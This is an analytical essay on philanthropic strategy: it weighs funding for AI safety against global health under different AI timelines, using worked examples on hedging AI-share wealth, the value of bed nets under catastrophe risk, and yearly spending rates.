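For example, a donor might have $100 million in AI shares and plan to give everything away in 2030. AI is equally likely to advance fast, making the shares worth $180 million, or to stall, making them worth $20 million. A diversified fund would be worth $100 million either way, so the two investments have the same average return. The donor will give everything to AI safety if AI advances fast and everything to health if it stalls. The two causes are equally cost-effective, and returns to giving diminish with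 η = 1.

| What the donor does now | Money for AI safety if AI is fast | Money for health if AI stalls | Certain sum that would do as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the shares | $180 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Sells half | $140 million | $60 million | $92 million |
| Sells all | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

When η is 1 and the chances are equal, the certain sum in the last column is the square root of the product of the two outcomes. Keeping all the shares is as bad as losing 40% of the money, because the donor has plenty in one future and almost nothing in the other. Selling half the shares avoids most of this harm.

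A donor who expects AI shares to do unusually well should keep some of them, but not all. If the shares would triple, instead of rising by 80%, when AI advances fast, their average gain would be 60%. Even then, the donor would do best to keep about 38% of them and sell the rest.

### Mission hedging

The answer changes for a donor who cares only about AI safety. If money for safety is useful only when AI advances fast, the donor should keep the shares and have $180 million instead of $100 million if that happens. Having only $20 million if AI stalls wouldn't matter, because there would be no urgent problem to spend it on.

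This is *mission hedging*, which means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed the idea for charitable endowments. A foundation that fights climate change might hold oil shares so that it has more to spend if the world burns more oil than expected. Unlike the safety donor, a health funder worried about a stall would hold assets that do well when AI disappoints, or at least avoid AI shares. Coefficient Giving's plan to give its shares in AI safety and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity is a poor hedge, since those shares could be worth least if AI stalls.

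Mission hedging has a serious weakness when timelines are short, because the gains may come too late. In the example, the safety donor could sell the shares and spend $100 million on research now, or wait and have $180 million once AI has advanced. Waiting is better only if a dollar spent later does at least 56% as much good as a dollar spent now. For a research project that takes three years, a later dollar could easily do less good than that. Some of the Anthropic founders' shares may stay locked until November 2027, and according to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, a superhuman AI researcher could exist by then.

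One company's share price is also only a rough guide to how dangerous AI is. On its first day Anthropic's stock rose 17% while the main US indexes fell more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Two trading days later it fell while the Nasdaq index jumped about 6%. The stock could fall even as AI became more dangerous, if Anthropic lost customers to a rival or if governments restricted the company after a serious accident. Shares in a mix of AI companies, chipmakers and power suppliers would follow AI progress more closely, though they would still lose value if governments restricted the whole industry.

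Investing in AI companies also creates a conflict of interest. A safety funder that gets richer when those companies do may hesitate to support rules that would slow them down, or outsiders may suspect it of hesitating. KSL reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. The money available for giving still depends on the stake's value.

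### Do specialised funders add up to a sensible split?

Specialised funders can produce a good overall split if each knows what the others are doing and some of them fill the gaps. Berger says that Coefficient Giving shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, whose first chosen causes overlap with its own. But gaps can still open. For example, small biological and nuclear projects that don't involve AI have one fewer place to apply because of the Transformative AI Fund's narrower remit.

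Early-AI bets still seem to be the smaller part of funding in 2026, based on a rough total. Coefficient Giving, the Gates Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation will together commit or spend about $12.5 billion, including about $1.3 billion (10%) for AI safety, biosecurity and AI resilience. In the simple model with a 30% chance of early AI, η = 1 and equal cost-effectiveness, the best share for early-AI bets would be 30%.

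The new donors could change that quickly. If they spent $37 billion a year, including the OpenAI Foundation's share, and put half of it into early-AI bets, those bets would receive about 40% of the combined total. If they put in a tenth, the share would stay at about 10%. At that level of spending, a few thousand Anthropic employees, seven founders and one foundation's board would have more influence on the overall split than every funder described so far.

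Nobody knows how newer funders will divide their money, and the common assumption that AI money will go to AI safety may be wrong. Anthropic's early gifts include $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in charities, neither of which is mainly an AI safety grant. At least one founder plans to donate to a US government savings scheme for children, and animal welfare groups also expect new support.

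Donors will find it harder to escape their common dependence on AI shares, whatever they prefer. Suppose the other donors in the two-scenario example hold $1 billion of AI shares between them and follow the same plan. They will have $1.8 billion for AI safety if AI advances fast and $200 million for health if it stalls. One more dollar does nine times as much good after a stall as after fast progress, so even a donor who thinks both futures equally likely should save for the stall. The real difference is smaller, because the Gates Foundation and governments would still pay for health. But the shared dependence weakens the case for mission hedging, since a safety donor who keeps AI shares will be rich at the same time as all the others.

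Charities are already preparing for the boom. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, found that many recipients would need a mobile phone to receive the money, so it has raised funds to build a supply chain for phones at about $15 each. If AI stalls before the shareholders sell, GiveDirectly will have the phones and staff but not the donations. Shareholders could prevent that by selling part of their stock as soon as the lock-up periods end and setting the proceeds aside for work that doesn't depend on AI.

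## Is it a mistake to move money out of global health because of AI timelines?

Donors who want to move money from global health to AI safety can make two claims. One is that transformative AI will make health work almost useless, either by solving the health problems or by killing everyone. The other is that health work will stay useful but AI safety does more good per dollar. Hayley Clatterbuck and a colleague at Rethink Priorities reject the first claim in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025) and deliberately leave the second open. One commenter replied that people favour AI work mainly because of the second claim, so rebutting the first changes little. Most arguments for keeping money in global health also address only the first claim.

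### How much is a saved life worth if a catastrophe may follow?

Most of the benefit of saving a child with a malaria net is the decades the child then lives, and an AI catastrophe could cut those short. Another commenter on Clatterbuck's article points out that nets last only about three years, and concludes that AI should make donors doubt nets only if they expect AI to change things within about four years. That is right about whether a net will save a child, but it leaves out the years the child could lose afterward.

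One small donor stopped giving to bed nets because of AI timelines. In the forum post *aaboyles's shortform*, aaboyles writes that they expect transformative AI to arrive before most of the returns from nets, so they now prefer projects that make people happier quickly.

How much this matters depends on the chance of a catastrophe. If a child would otherwise live 60 more years, and there is a probability c that everyone dies in year T, the expected gain from saving the child is

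T + (1 − c) × (60 − T)

With a 10% chance of catastrophe in year 10, the child can expect 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 years, about 8% fewer than 60. The last column of the table shows GiveWell's estimate of $4,100 per death prevented, divided by the expected years.

| Chance of a fatal catastrophe | Expected years if it would come in year 3 | Expected years if it would come in year 10 | Cost per expected year (year 10) |
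|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | $68 |
| 10% | 54 | 55 | $75 |
| 30% | 43 | 45 | $91 |
| 50% | 32 | 35 | $117 |
| 90% | 9 | 15 | $273 |

The case for bed nets depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe and very little on its date. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years and thinks it will probably go well has almost no reason to stop funding nets. To reach aaboyles's conclusion, a donor needs a high probability of catastrophe or a reason not to count the years after AI arrives. Coefficient Giving's funding bar is about $100 per year of healthy life, so on this rough comparison nets would still meet it unless the chance of catastrophe in year 10 was above 38%.

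Deworming is far more exposed, because its benefits arrive decades later as income. SoGive found that GiveWell discounted future prevented deaths by 0.5% a year in one model, compared with 4% for income. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread over ten years is about 1% a year. A funder who believes in that risk could add it to the 0.5% and discount prevented deaths by about 1.5% a year, but has no reason to use a rate near 4%.

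ScienceMon (2025) argues in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that short timelines are a reason to give more to global health now, because by 2040 the donor may be dead or the need much smaller. This argument and Coefficient Giving's similar one are good reasons to give to health sooner rather than later, but they don't show that health is a better use of the money than AI safety, which could affect whether transformative AI goes horribly.

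### Could surviving until AI arrives be worth more than usual?

A child who is alive when AI transforms medicine might live far more than another 60 years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Bostrom is writing about when to build superintelligence and doesn't apply these figures to health charities.

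Even a small chance of such a long life would outweigh a larger chance of catastrophe. Suppose that in year 10 there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, a 5% chance that the child gains another 1,400 years, and an 85% chance that the child has the usual 50 years left. The expected gain from saving the child is 10 + 70 + 42.5 = 122.5 years, about twice the 60 years the child would gain if AI never arrived.

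AI timelines could also change which health programmes look best. A commenter on *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* suggests looking for cheap ways to keep people alive until aligned AI (AI that does what people intend) appears, such as cheaper mosquito nets that stop working after a year. The commenter offers this as speculation and hasn't worked out the costs.

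But longer lives strengthen the case for AI safety more than the case for nets. On the same assumptions, the value of saving the child slightly more than doubles, from 55 years to 122.5. The value of preventing the catastrophe nearly triples, because each person it would have killed can now expect about 116 more years instead of 40. Longer lives are therefore a reason to choose nets over deworming or schooling, but not over AI safety.

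### Will AI's benefits reach the poorest?

Health charities will still be needed if AI makes rich countries richer and leaves poor ones much as they are. A commenter on *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* argues that industrialisation and computing didn't help everyone equally and that poor people often waited a long time for the benefits. The post's author replies that the Industrial Revolution probably lifted more people in poor countries out of poverty than any known health programme. The commenter accepts that it reduced poverty overall, but the dispute is about speed. If AI's benefits take 50 years to reach poor countries, people there will still need malaria nets in 2035.

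HIV treatment is a recent example of how little an invention can achieve by itself. Clatterbuck and her colleague note that excellent drugs already exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them. They cite an estimate that this will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Even if AI discovers better drugs, governments may not pay for them. Malaria may be easier to solve than most problems because no industry would profit from using AI to prolong it.

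This argument doesn't apply if there is a catastrophe, and it supports funding clinics, nets and vaccination teams more than funding laboratory research that AI might do within a year.

A continued need for charity seems to conflict with the hope of very long lives, since a family that can't get a malaria drug is unlikely to get rejuvenation therapy. But both could be true of the same child at different ages. A five-year-old saved by a bed net in 2027 will be 45 in 2067, and could live through four decades in which charity is still needed before rejuvenation therapy reaches them.

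### Forecasts that differ by decades

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (OscarD, 2022) contrasted two forecasts of the year by which transformative AI would have a 50% chance of arriving. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had just estimated 2040, while a survey of 738 experts by the research group AI Impacts gave 2059. Current forecasts are just as far apart, even allowing for their different definitions.

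Experts have also been wrong about how far a technology would change the world. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that nuclear weapons would almost certainly lead to one of three outcomes by 2000: the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Clatterbuck and her colleague use his mistake to argue that funders should keep some confidence in causes other than AI, though they accept that today's forecasters may be right.

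Russell's failure is weak evidence that AI will be less important than people expect. Forecasters have recently made the opposite error by underestimating how fast AI would improve. Since forecasts have been wrong in both directions, a funder should be less certain of any arrival date, including late ones.

Uncertainty is a better argument for nets, because their value changes so little between forecasts. Saving the child is worth an expected 59 years of life if the chance of a fatal catastrophe in year 10 is 2%, and 50 years, or 15% less, if the chance is 20%. An AI safety project that would remove one thousandth of the risk is worth ten times as much at 20% as at 2%. Nets should therefore appeal to a funder who wants to be fairly sure of doing some good. A funder who cares only about the average result should use 11%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, at which the safety project is still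 worth more than half of what it is worth at 20%.

### Falling aid and rising child deaths

Need in poor countries is growing while funders debate AI. Gates blames lower aid from rich countries for a rise of about 200,000 in deaths of children under five in 2025. In his annual letter, which Pringle reprinted, he warns that a 20% fall in health funding could lead to 12 million more child deaths by 2045, or about 600,000 a year.

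The cuts may be much deeper than 20%. *An Emergency in Global Health*, an article in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, reports that global health aid peaked at $80.3 billion during the Covid-19 pandemic and could fall to $36.2 billion by 2030. The United States cut its health aid by an estimated 67% in 2025, and the United Kingdom reduced its payments by 39%. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would replace only about 2% of the $44.1 billion fall from the peak, though the fall from a normal year would be smaller because the peak was unusually high.

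Most of these deaths are preventable. GiveWell cites under-five death rates of 40.8 per 1,000 births in low- and middle-income countries and 5.1 in rich ones. If children in poorer countries died at the rich-country rate, seven in eight of these deaths wouldn't happen.

A bigger problem doesn't always make the next dollar more useful, though. That depends on whether the cuts leave good programmes without money, and some clearly have. By July 2026, GiveWell had put around $50 million, about an eighth of its grants that year, into urgent gaps in areas such as HIV treatment, family planning and malaria prevention. But GiveWell also lowered its funding bar in 2026 because it expected to raise more money. The weakest grant it will now make does less good than the weakest it would have made before, despite the aid cuts, though the bar might have fallen further without them.

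### Measured results in health and guesses in AI safety

Health funders can find out whether many of their programmes work, but no trial can show how much an interpretability grant reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving says that GiveWell's grants have stronger feedback loops than many other areas it funds. One of these grants paid for azithromycin, an antibiotic, for infants in Burkina Faso after a large randomised trial elsewhere found that mass treatment cut child deaths by about 14%. If a later trial found no effect, GiveWell could stop recommending the drug.

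Results are easier to measure in global health than in AI safety, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Coefficient Giving believes its past support for GiveWell's recommendations has saved over 100,000 lives, but that figure is an estimate from GiveWell's models, which apply trial results to other places and years. AI safety researchers can also test parts of their work, such as whether a method catches a model trained to deceive, though they can't yet test whether the method would work on a much more capable system.

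AI safety work could also do harm. Clatterbuck and her colleague warn that it might make transformative AI more likely, perhaps by making AI systems more useful and so speeding their development. If a project has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is 40% of what it would be if success were certain. That is a good reason to prefer a health grant that looked half as effective as the safety project before counting the possible harm, but not one that looked a tenth as effective.

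Reid thinks funding bars already reflect the advantages of GiveWell's safer grants. If so, a funder that discounts AI safety for uncertainty and then gives global health a bonus for being measurable may be counting the same advantage twice.

### How small a change in the odds would be enough?

Supporters of AI safety can accept nearly everything above and still want to move the money. An AI catastrophe would kill so many people that even a tiny reduction in its probability could do more good than a large health budget.

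For example, a funder could take $1 billion from health grants that cost $100 for each year of healthy life. It would give up 10 million years. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive, with 40 years left on average, would destroy 320 billion years. Moving the money does more good if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

10 million ÷ 320 billion = 1 in 32,000

or about 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the $1 billion only has to bring it down to 9.997%. The calculation leaves out future generations completely, so a funder can't dismiss it by saying that it cares only about people alive today.

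The result does need other assumptions, and the table changes three of them.

| Assumption | How far $1 billion must lower the risk |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills everyone, health costs $100 per year of life, safety work never backfires | 0.003 points |
| Health grants cost $50 per year of life | 0.006 points |
| Safety work has a 30% chance of backfiring | 0.008 points when it works |
| Catastrophe kills a tenth of the population | 0.03 points |
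| All three changes together | 0.16 points when it works |

Nobody knows how much $1 billion of AI safety work would achieve. If $10 billion reduced a 10% risk to 9%, each billion would lower it by an average of 0.1 percentage points. That is about 32 times the reduction required in the first row, but less than the last row requires. The next billion would probably reduce the risk by less than the average, and it would help only if researchers could use it effectively before transformative AI arrives.

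The funder must also accept a very small chance of making a difference. Even if $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, there is a 99.9% chance that it doesn't decide whether the catastrophe happens. Clatterbuck and her colleague point out that work on such risks is less attractive to someone who dislikes projects that will probably achieve nothing. Under Karnofsky's approach, a funder accepts that chance when the possible gain is large enough, but a funder could reasonably want more evidence before giving up the roughly 240,000 lives that $1 billion would save at GiveWell's cost per life saved with nets.

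Short timelines alone are therefore a poor reason to cut programmes that save lives quickly. The case for moving the money depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how far additional spending can reduce that likelihood, and a funder making this case should estimate both numerically. Timelines are a better reason to cut health and development projects that take decades to produce benefits. A commenter on Clatterbuck's article suggests a compromise, with less money for slow projects, more for AI and no cuts to work on nuclear and pandemic risks, which AI might make worse.

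Another question is whether AI might reduce the value of other causes by 50–90% rather than eliminate it. Clatterbuck and her colleague agree that AI could greatly reduce the value of many projects, but they reject a standard discount for whole causes because it could also make some projects more valuable. The calculations here support them, since nets and deworming are both global health projects, but the same forecast affects their estimated value very differently.

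Other critics think that returning to global health would be the mistake. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) disagrees with those who want the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, to refocus on causes like global health. He argues that it should help society through the arrival of AGI, including by working on neglected subjects such as AI persuasion and the welfare of AI systems. His proposal is about the movement's direction, and its members could follow it while large foundations kept paying for bed nets.

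### Has any large funder cut global health because of AI?

No large funder appears to have moved money out of global health because of AI timelines. Coefficient Giving, the large funder with the strongest stated belief in early transformative AI, is putting more money into global health. It raised one 2026 commitment within its global health and wellbeing work from $175 million to $1 billion. According to GiveWell, the original amount would have been a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's grants that year. The new amount is about 40% of a total of roughly $2.5 billion. In September Coefficient Giving said it was also expanding the rest of its global health and wellbeing work in 2026 and 2027.

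GiveWell expects its grants to more than double in 2026. Child health is still the Gates Foundation's top priority, even with its new spending on AI tools. The clearest recent cut by a large funder came in 2022, when Open Philanthropy, whose available assets had fallen 40%, reduced its planned support for GiveWell.

Priorities can still change while totals rise. If AI safety and biosecurity had kept their 2024 share of Coefficient Giving's budget, other causes might get about $400 million more in 2026. But some of the growth in the total comes from the value of AI companies and from donors who want to fund AI safety, and that money might never have been available for health.

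The same question came up when Dalva criticised the $1 billion for GiveWell, arguing that donations to AI, biosecurity and several other causes would do much more good over ten years. Another forum user replied that Coefficient Giving had so much more to give that the health grants might not take much from those causes. Dalva was much less opposed on that assumption.

Work on other catastrophic risks may have lost more funding to AI than global health has. One commenter on Clatterbuck's article believed in 2025 that funding for global poverty was holding steady while funding for catastrophic risks other than AI had fallen dramatically. EA Funds' decision to replace its Long-Term Future Fund with one for transformative AI fits that pattern, but Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget more than doubled in 2026.

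AI timelines seem to have had little effect on the daily work of health charities, at least until recently. In a 2022 comment on *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, an Against Malaria Foundation employee, speaking personally, said timelines didn't matter to their work on making net distributions more efficient. They were paying closer attention to vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a mosquito population.

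A fall in health giving in 2027 wouldn't necessarily mean AI had started to displace it. Coefficient Giving has described the $1 billion as a one-off surge, so its support for GiveWell could drop by hundreds of millions of dollars even if its view of AI stayed the same.

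## Do funders still give too little weight to short timelines?

Critics who think large funders still underreact to short timelines make four separate claims:

- funders' budgets lag behind what their leaders now believe;
- donors should spend AI safety money before the decisive years, not during or after them;
- people who fund other causes still plan as if AI will change very little;
- donors with AI wealth give it away too slowly.

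A funder can make one of these mistakes without making the others. For example, the OpenAI Foundation could give ten times as fast without raising the share that goes to AI safety.

### Do budgets lag behind beliefs?

Coefficient Giving says the "vast majority" of its work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on transformative AI. It has issued a call for proposals to narrow that gap, with funding equal to 1–3% of this year's commitment to GiveWell.

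This is good evidence that its health and growth teams have done little planning for AI, but weaker evidence that they are funding the wrong things. Malaria nets keep most of their value if transformative AI arrives early, even if nobody considered AI when choosing them. The lag matters more for work on economic growth, because a growth programme might be promoting industries, such as call centres and software outsourcing, that AI could eliminate as routes out of poverty.

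Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget also lagged, but it has mostly caught up. Since Berger changed his mind about the pace of AI, AI safety and biosecurity have grown to about half of the organisation's annual commitments. In the simple model with η = 1 and equal cost-effectiveness, half is the right share for a funder who sees a 50% chance of early arrival. The right share rises to about 83% if that funder thinks AI safety does five times as much good per dollar.

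The Gates Foundation's spending plans lag more clearly behind its founder's views on AI. Bill Gates expects AI to disrupt many professions within about ten years, but the foundation still plans to spend at a nearly even rate until 2045.

### Should donors spend before the decisive years?

*We need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late. New staff need time before they can contribute, and organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies. Donors who are only now becoming rich from AI may not be ready in time, so the early money has to come from people who already have cash.

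Some work is worth more if it happens late, though. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, explains that distant threats are harder to understand, so work on the details of a threat is better done when the threat is near. Work that sets a field's direction or helps it grow is worth more early.

MacAskill thinks large donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by the charitable funding platform Manifund, a draft of his suggested they give away about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30–50% would be better. It argues that the future donors who take AI seriously already hold AI shares, so the total money for AI safety will grow faster than any one donor's investments. Money would then be scarcer now than later, so a dollar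 given today would be more useful.

The disagreement is partly about values. One commenter on *Contra MacAskill* suggests that saving makes more sense to someone who thinks reaching the best possible future matters far more than avoiding extinction, and who expects to have more influence over that future once the explosion begins. Another points out that MacAskill still sees current opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

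Several people have tried to calculate what share of their capital donors should spend on AI safety each year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* weighs the chance of finishing enough safety research in time against the investment returns that donors give up by spending. It recommends investing everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, spending about 3% a year in the decades around the median date for AGI, and spending less after that if AGI hasn't arrived. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* finds that even a short timeline never justifies spending more than 5% a year. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that donors should together spend at least 5% a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%.

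| Source | Advice | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's draft, according to Manifund | 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029 | 1.5% |
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* | 30% of capital per decade near the median date | 3% |
| *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* | Low, even with an aggressive timeline | At most 5% |
| Cook and Corlouer | Faster than in 2022 | 5–35% |
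| Manifund | 30–50% of the current budget before the end of 2029 | 9–15% |

Coefficient Giving is now well inside this range. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected Good Ventures to provide about $1 billion for AI in 2026. That is roughly 5% of the $21 billion Tuna and Moskovitz had left when Forbes India profiled them, or 10% if only half of that is for AI and other long-term causes. Their fortune has probably grown since, which would lower both percentages.

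Getting the spending rate wrong may not do much harm. Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule was usually 5–15% better than spending only each year's interest.

Funders also have a practical argument for keeping a reserve. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra discussed a plan for Coefficient Giving to hold billions of dollars until AI began to automate AI research, then quickly buy AI labour to work on safety. When she spoke, over 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money went to salaries. If AI systems become better than most grantees, she thinks most of the money should go to computing instead.

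Cotra also described how the plan could fail. The leading company might keep its best models to itself or charge enormous prices for them, and a funder might hesitate until it was too late. She doesn't think donors should wait for that moment to act. Stockpiles of masks and vaccines, for example, take a long time to build, and AI may not help much with the manufacturing.

### Do other causes plan as if nothing will change?

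Some people who work in other causes make this criticism themselves. Conrad (2026), who makes grants for alternatives to meat, does so in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*. He sees at least a 50% chance that AGI or transformative AI will arrive within one to six years, but says he and his colleagues aren't acting as if they had taken this into account. He wrote the post quickly and is about 70% confident that some version of his claim is true.

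Suppose the median arrival date for transformative AI is six years away and the hazard rate is constant. A meat-substitute project that takes two years has a 79% chance of finishing before AI arrives. One that takes ten years has a 31% chance, and if AI arrives first, it might do much of the same research in a fraction of the time. A grantmaker who believed Conrad's forecast would need a strong reason to choose the ten-year project.

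Another forum post asks funders of global health and animal welfare to assume that AI will reshape the world over the next 10 to 15 years and check whether their projects would still make sense. The post expresses doubt that projects that fail this test are the best use of money. One commenter objected that people often get such forecasts wrong and that investors weren't expecting transformative AI soon. The point about investors is weaker now that they value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, though that valuation doesn't prove that they expect AI to transform the whole economy.

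Funders could apply this test without switching causes. In animal welfare, it might mean persuading AI developers to give weight to animals' interests. One advocate fears that advanced AI will otherwise preserve most people's indifference to animal suffering. In global health, it would mean examining the slowest projects first.

Few funders seem to account for short timelines systematically. When it announced its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving noted that global health philanthropy "has historically assumed relative continuity with the past". The criticism that funders give short timelines too little weight is fairest for slow work such as crop research or schooling.

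### Are donors with AI wealth too slow?

*$1 billion is not enough*, a March 2026 forum post, argues that the OpenAI Foundation's plan to give at least $1 billion over the following year was far too small. If the foundation's stake in OpenAI legally counted as an endowment, the foundation would have to give away 5% of the stake's value each year. That was over $7 billion when the stake was worth about $150 billion, and would be $12.5 billion at the September value of $250 billion. The post's author would be satisfied if the foundation gave away its pledged $25 billion within two years.

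At the planned rate of $1 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take at least 25 years to fulfil. OpenAI said the $1 billion includes early investments towards the pledge, along with money for jobs and community programmes.

The post argues that the foundation should give money away quickly whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company collapses, the money will disappear. If it builds AI that transforms the world, the foundation will be immensely rich but irrelevant. And if its value keeps climbing, the foundation can afford to give billions now. One commenter replied that grantees might rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. The author answered that a foundation that struggles to spend a large share of $150 billion would find it even harder to spend a large share of $15 trillion.

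Another commenter defended the slow start. Coefficient Giving directed about $4 billion from 2014 to mid-2025 and didn't pass $1 billion in a year until 2025, while the OpenAI Foundation is trying to do so almost immediately. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* compares the significance of this jump to that of OpenAI's commercial restructuring. The commenter would prefer a public commitment to reach 5% of assets by 2028.

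That demand seems better because it gives the foundation time to hire and would let outsiders check whether it was on schedule. But the foundation's slow pace may be consistent with its own beliefs. Altman, who sits on its board, expects very powerful AI soon, but the other members' timelines are less clear.

The post suggests giving the extra money to GiveWell, GiveDirectly and Coefficient Giving, so much of it would probably go to malaria nets and cash transfers. This is a case for giving sooner, but it does little to show that AI safety could use the billions.

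### Would the GiveWell money have gone to AI safety?

In objecting to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell, Eric Dalva assumes that money spent on health is unavailable for better causes. Besides AI and biosecurity, the causes Dalva listed included American democracy, reproductive technology and new farming technology. Asked to explain, Dalva called the last two underfunded and promising, and admitted being so pessimistic about global health that other causes didn't have to be very good to beat it.

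The reply is that Coefficient Giving has far more than $1 billion to give, because Moskovitz's investments have grown and money is expected from Anthropic. This doesn't settle the question, because AI safety's budget could have risen even further without the GiveWell commitment.

Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending probably couldn't have risen by the full $825 million this year, because the organization is short of grantmakers. A new grantmaker on its AI team will likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. At those rates, directing another $825 million would take between 8 and 28 more grantmakers. For health, Coefficient Giving could give the money to GiveWell to distribute, but AI safety has no equivalent organization.

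The health grants could still displace AI grants later, because money spent on nets in 2026 can't pay for safety research in 2028. But if Coefficient Giving treats the commitment as an advance on future health budgets, the money will come out of later health grants instead. It calls the increase a one-off surge, which is consistent with an advance but doesn't prove it is one.

### How much can AI safety absorb?

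AI safety has absorbed far more money than it could a few years ago. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 are about six times their 2024 level. But this growth doesn't show that the last grants are as good as the first.

The most immediate limit is the number of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's AI team had about 45 people when Cotra gave her interview. By the organization's estimate of how much a new grantmaker can give away, an extra $1 billion a year would require 10 to 33 more grantmakers, which is difficult but possible. An extra $10 billion a year would require 100 to 330.

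Commenters on the hiring post doubted that the shortage had to be so severe. One of them, who sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars, and the commenter asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap: it might want money from other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving, its extra work might fall below the funding bar, it might have grown since its last grant, or it might be waiting for staff to consider a renewal. Only the last two reasons suggest that more grantmakers would help. The grantmaker also said that most of the new staff time would probably go into planning and finding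 founders. To make room for this work, the team had already closed an open call for proposals.

People to do the work are also scarce, partly because AI companies pay so much. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for enough money to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. This makes it easier to spend money, but some of the extra spending buys no extra work. If 2,000 researchers each cost $250,000 a year and their employers raise that to $400,000, the field spends another $300 million a year without gaining any researchers. The raise is worthwhile only if it keeps good people from leaving or attracts better ones.

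Rejection rates would help show how many good candidates and projects go unfunded, but funders rarely publish them. Coefficient Giving reports that the MATS training programme admits 4–7% of applicants. MATS says over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, so the field has been able to employ most of the people MATS trains. Nobody outside MATS knows how many rejected applicants would have done nearly as well.

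Fundable organisations are the hardest to produce quickly. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, but it doesn't say how many it refuses. At the same time, its AI staff think the world needs dozens of projects that nobody has started, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors.

Politics could absorb more money. One critic of MacAskill's advice expects $20 billion of spending on the 2026 US elections and considers wise leadership during an intelligence explosion extremely valuable. But American charities, including foundations and donor-advised funds, can't pay for election campaigns. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* regretted putting money into a donor-advised fund because of this kind of restriction.

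This suggests that AI safety could use perhaps another billion or two a year by 2028 if funders hire and start organisations now, but not that it could use the tens of billions that dozens of donors hope to give over the next several years.

### What could go wrong with spending faster?

Rushed grants can do harm. One commenter on the hiring post thinks Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight and wants a public account of what went wrong. Large sums can also attract fraud and mediocre research, and even some people who want the OpenAI Foundation to give much faster accept that this risk is greater in AI safety than in public health, where evaluators have years of practice.

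Suppose that 10% of grants turn out harmful after a six-month investigation, and 20% do after a two-week one. If a good grant does one unit of good and a harmful one does one unit of harm, the shorter investigation lowers the average good per grant from 0.8 to 0.6. A funder whose median estimate for transformative AI is ten years away would put the chance of it arriving during those six months at only about 3%, so avoiding the delay can't by itself make up for a 25% loss. But if shorter investigations let the same staff make twice as many grants, the total good rises by half. The best argument for speed is therefore the shortage of grantmakers, though it fails if harmful grants do much more damage than good ones do good.

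Faster spending also leaves less money if transformative AI arrives late. With a constant hazard rate and a ten-year median, there is a 25% chance that it won't have arrived within 20 years. Other donors may not make up the difference, because slow AI progress would shrink the fortunes Manifund expects them to bring.

When the FTX Future Fund began giving in 2022, one forum user recalls, many people left their jobs to start new organisations. A few months later its money was gone, and many more people were competing for the remaining AI safety funding. Donors can still learn which grants work by spending quickly, but they should avoid creating organisations that only they can sustain.

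### What would a funder with a ten-year median do?

Suppose a funder has $10 billion for AI safety and a hazard rate of 6.7% a year, which gives a ten-year median. Its spending in a given year helps only if transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, and η is 1. The best plan is then to spend the same fraction of the remaining money every year, and that fraction is the hazard rate:

x_t = h × W_t

Here x_t is spending in year t, h is the hazard rate and W_t is the money left at the start of that year. The table assumes no investment returns.

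| Years from now | Chance that AI has arrived | Spent so far | Next year's spending if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | $670 million |
| 3 | 19% | $1.9 billion | $540 million |
| 5 | 29% | $2.9 billion | $470 million |
| 10 | 50% | $5.0 billion | $330 million |
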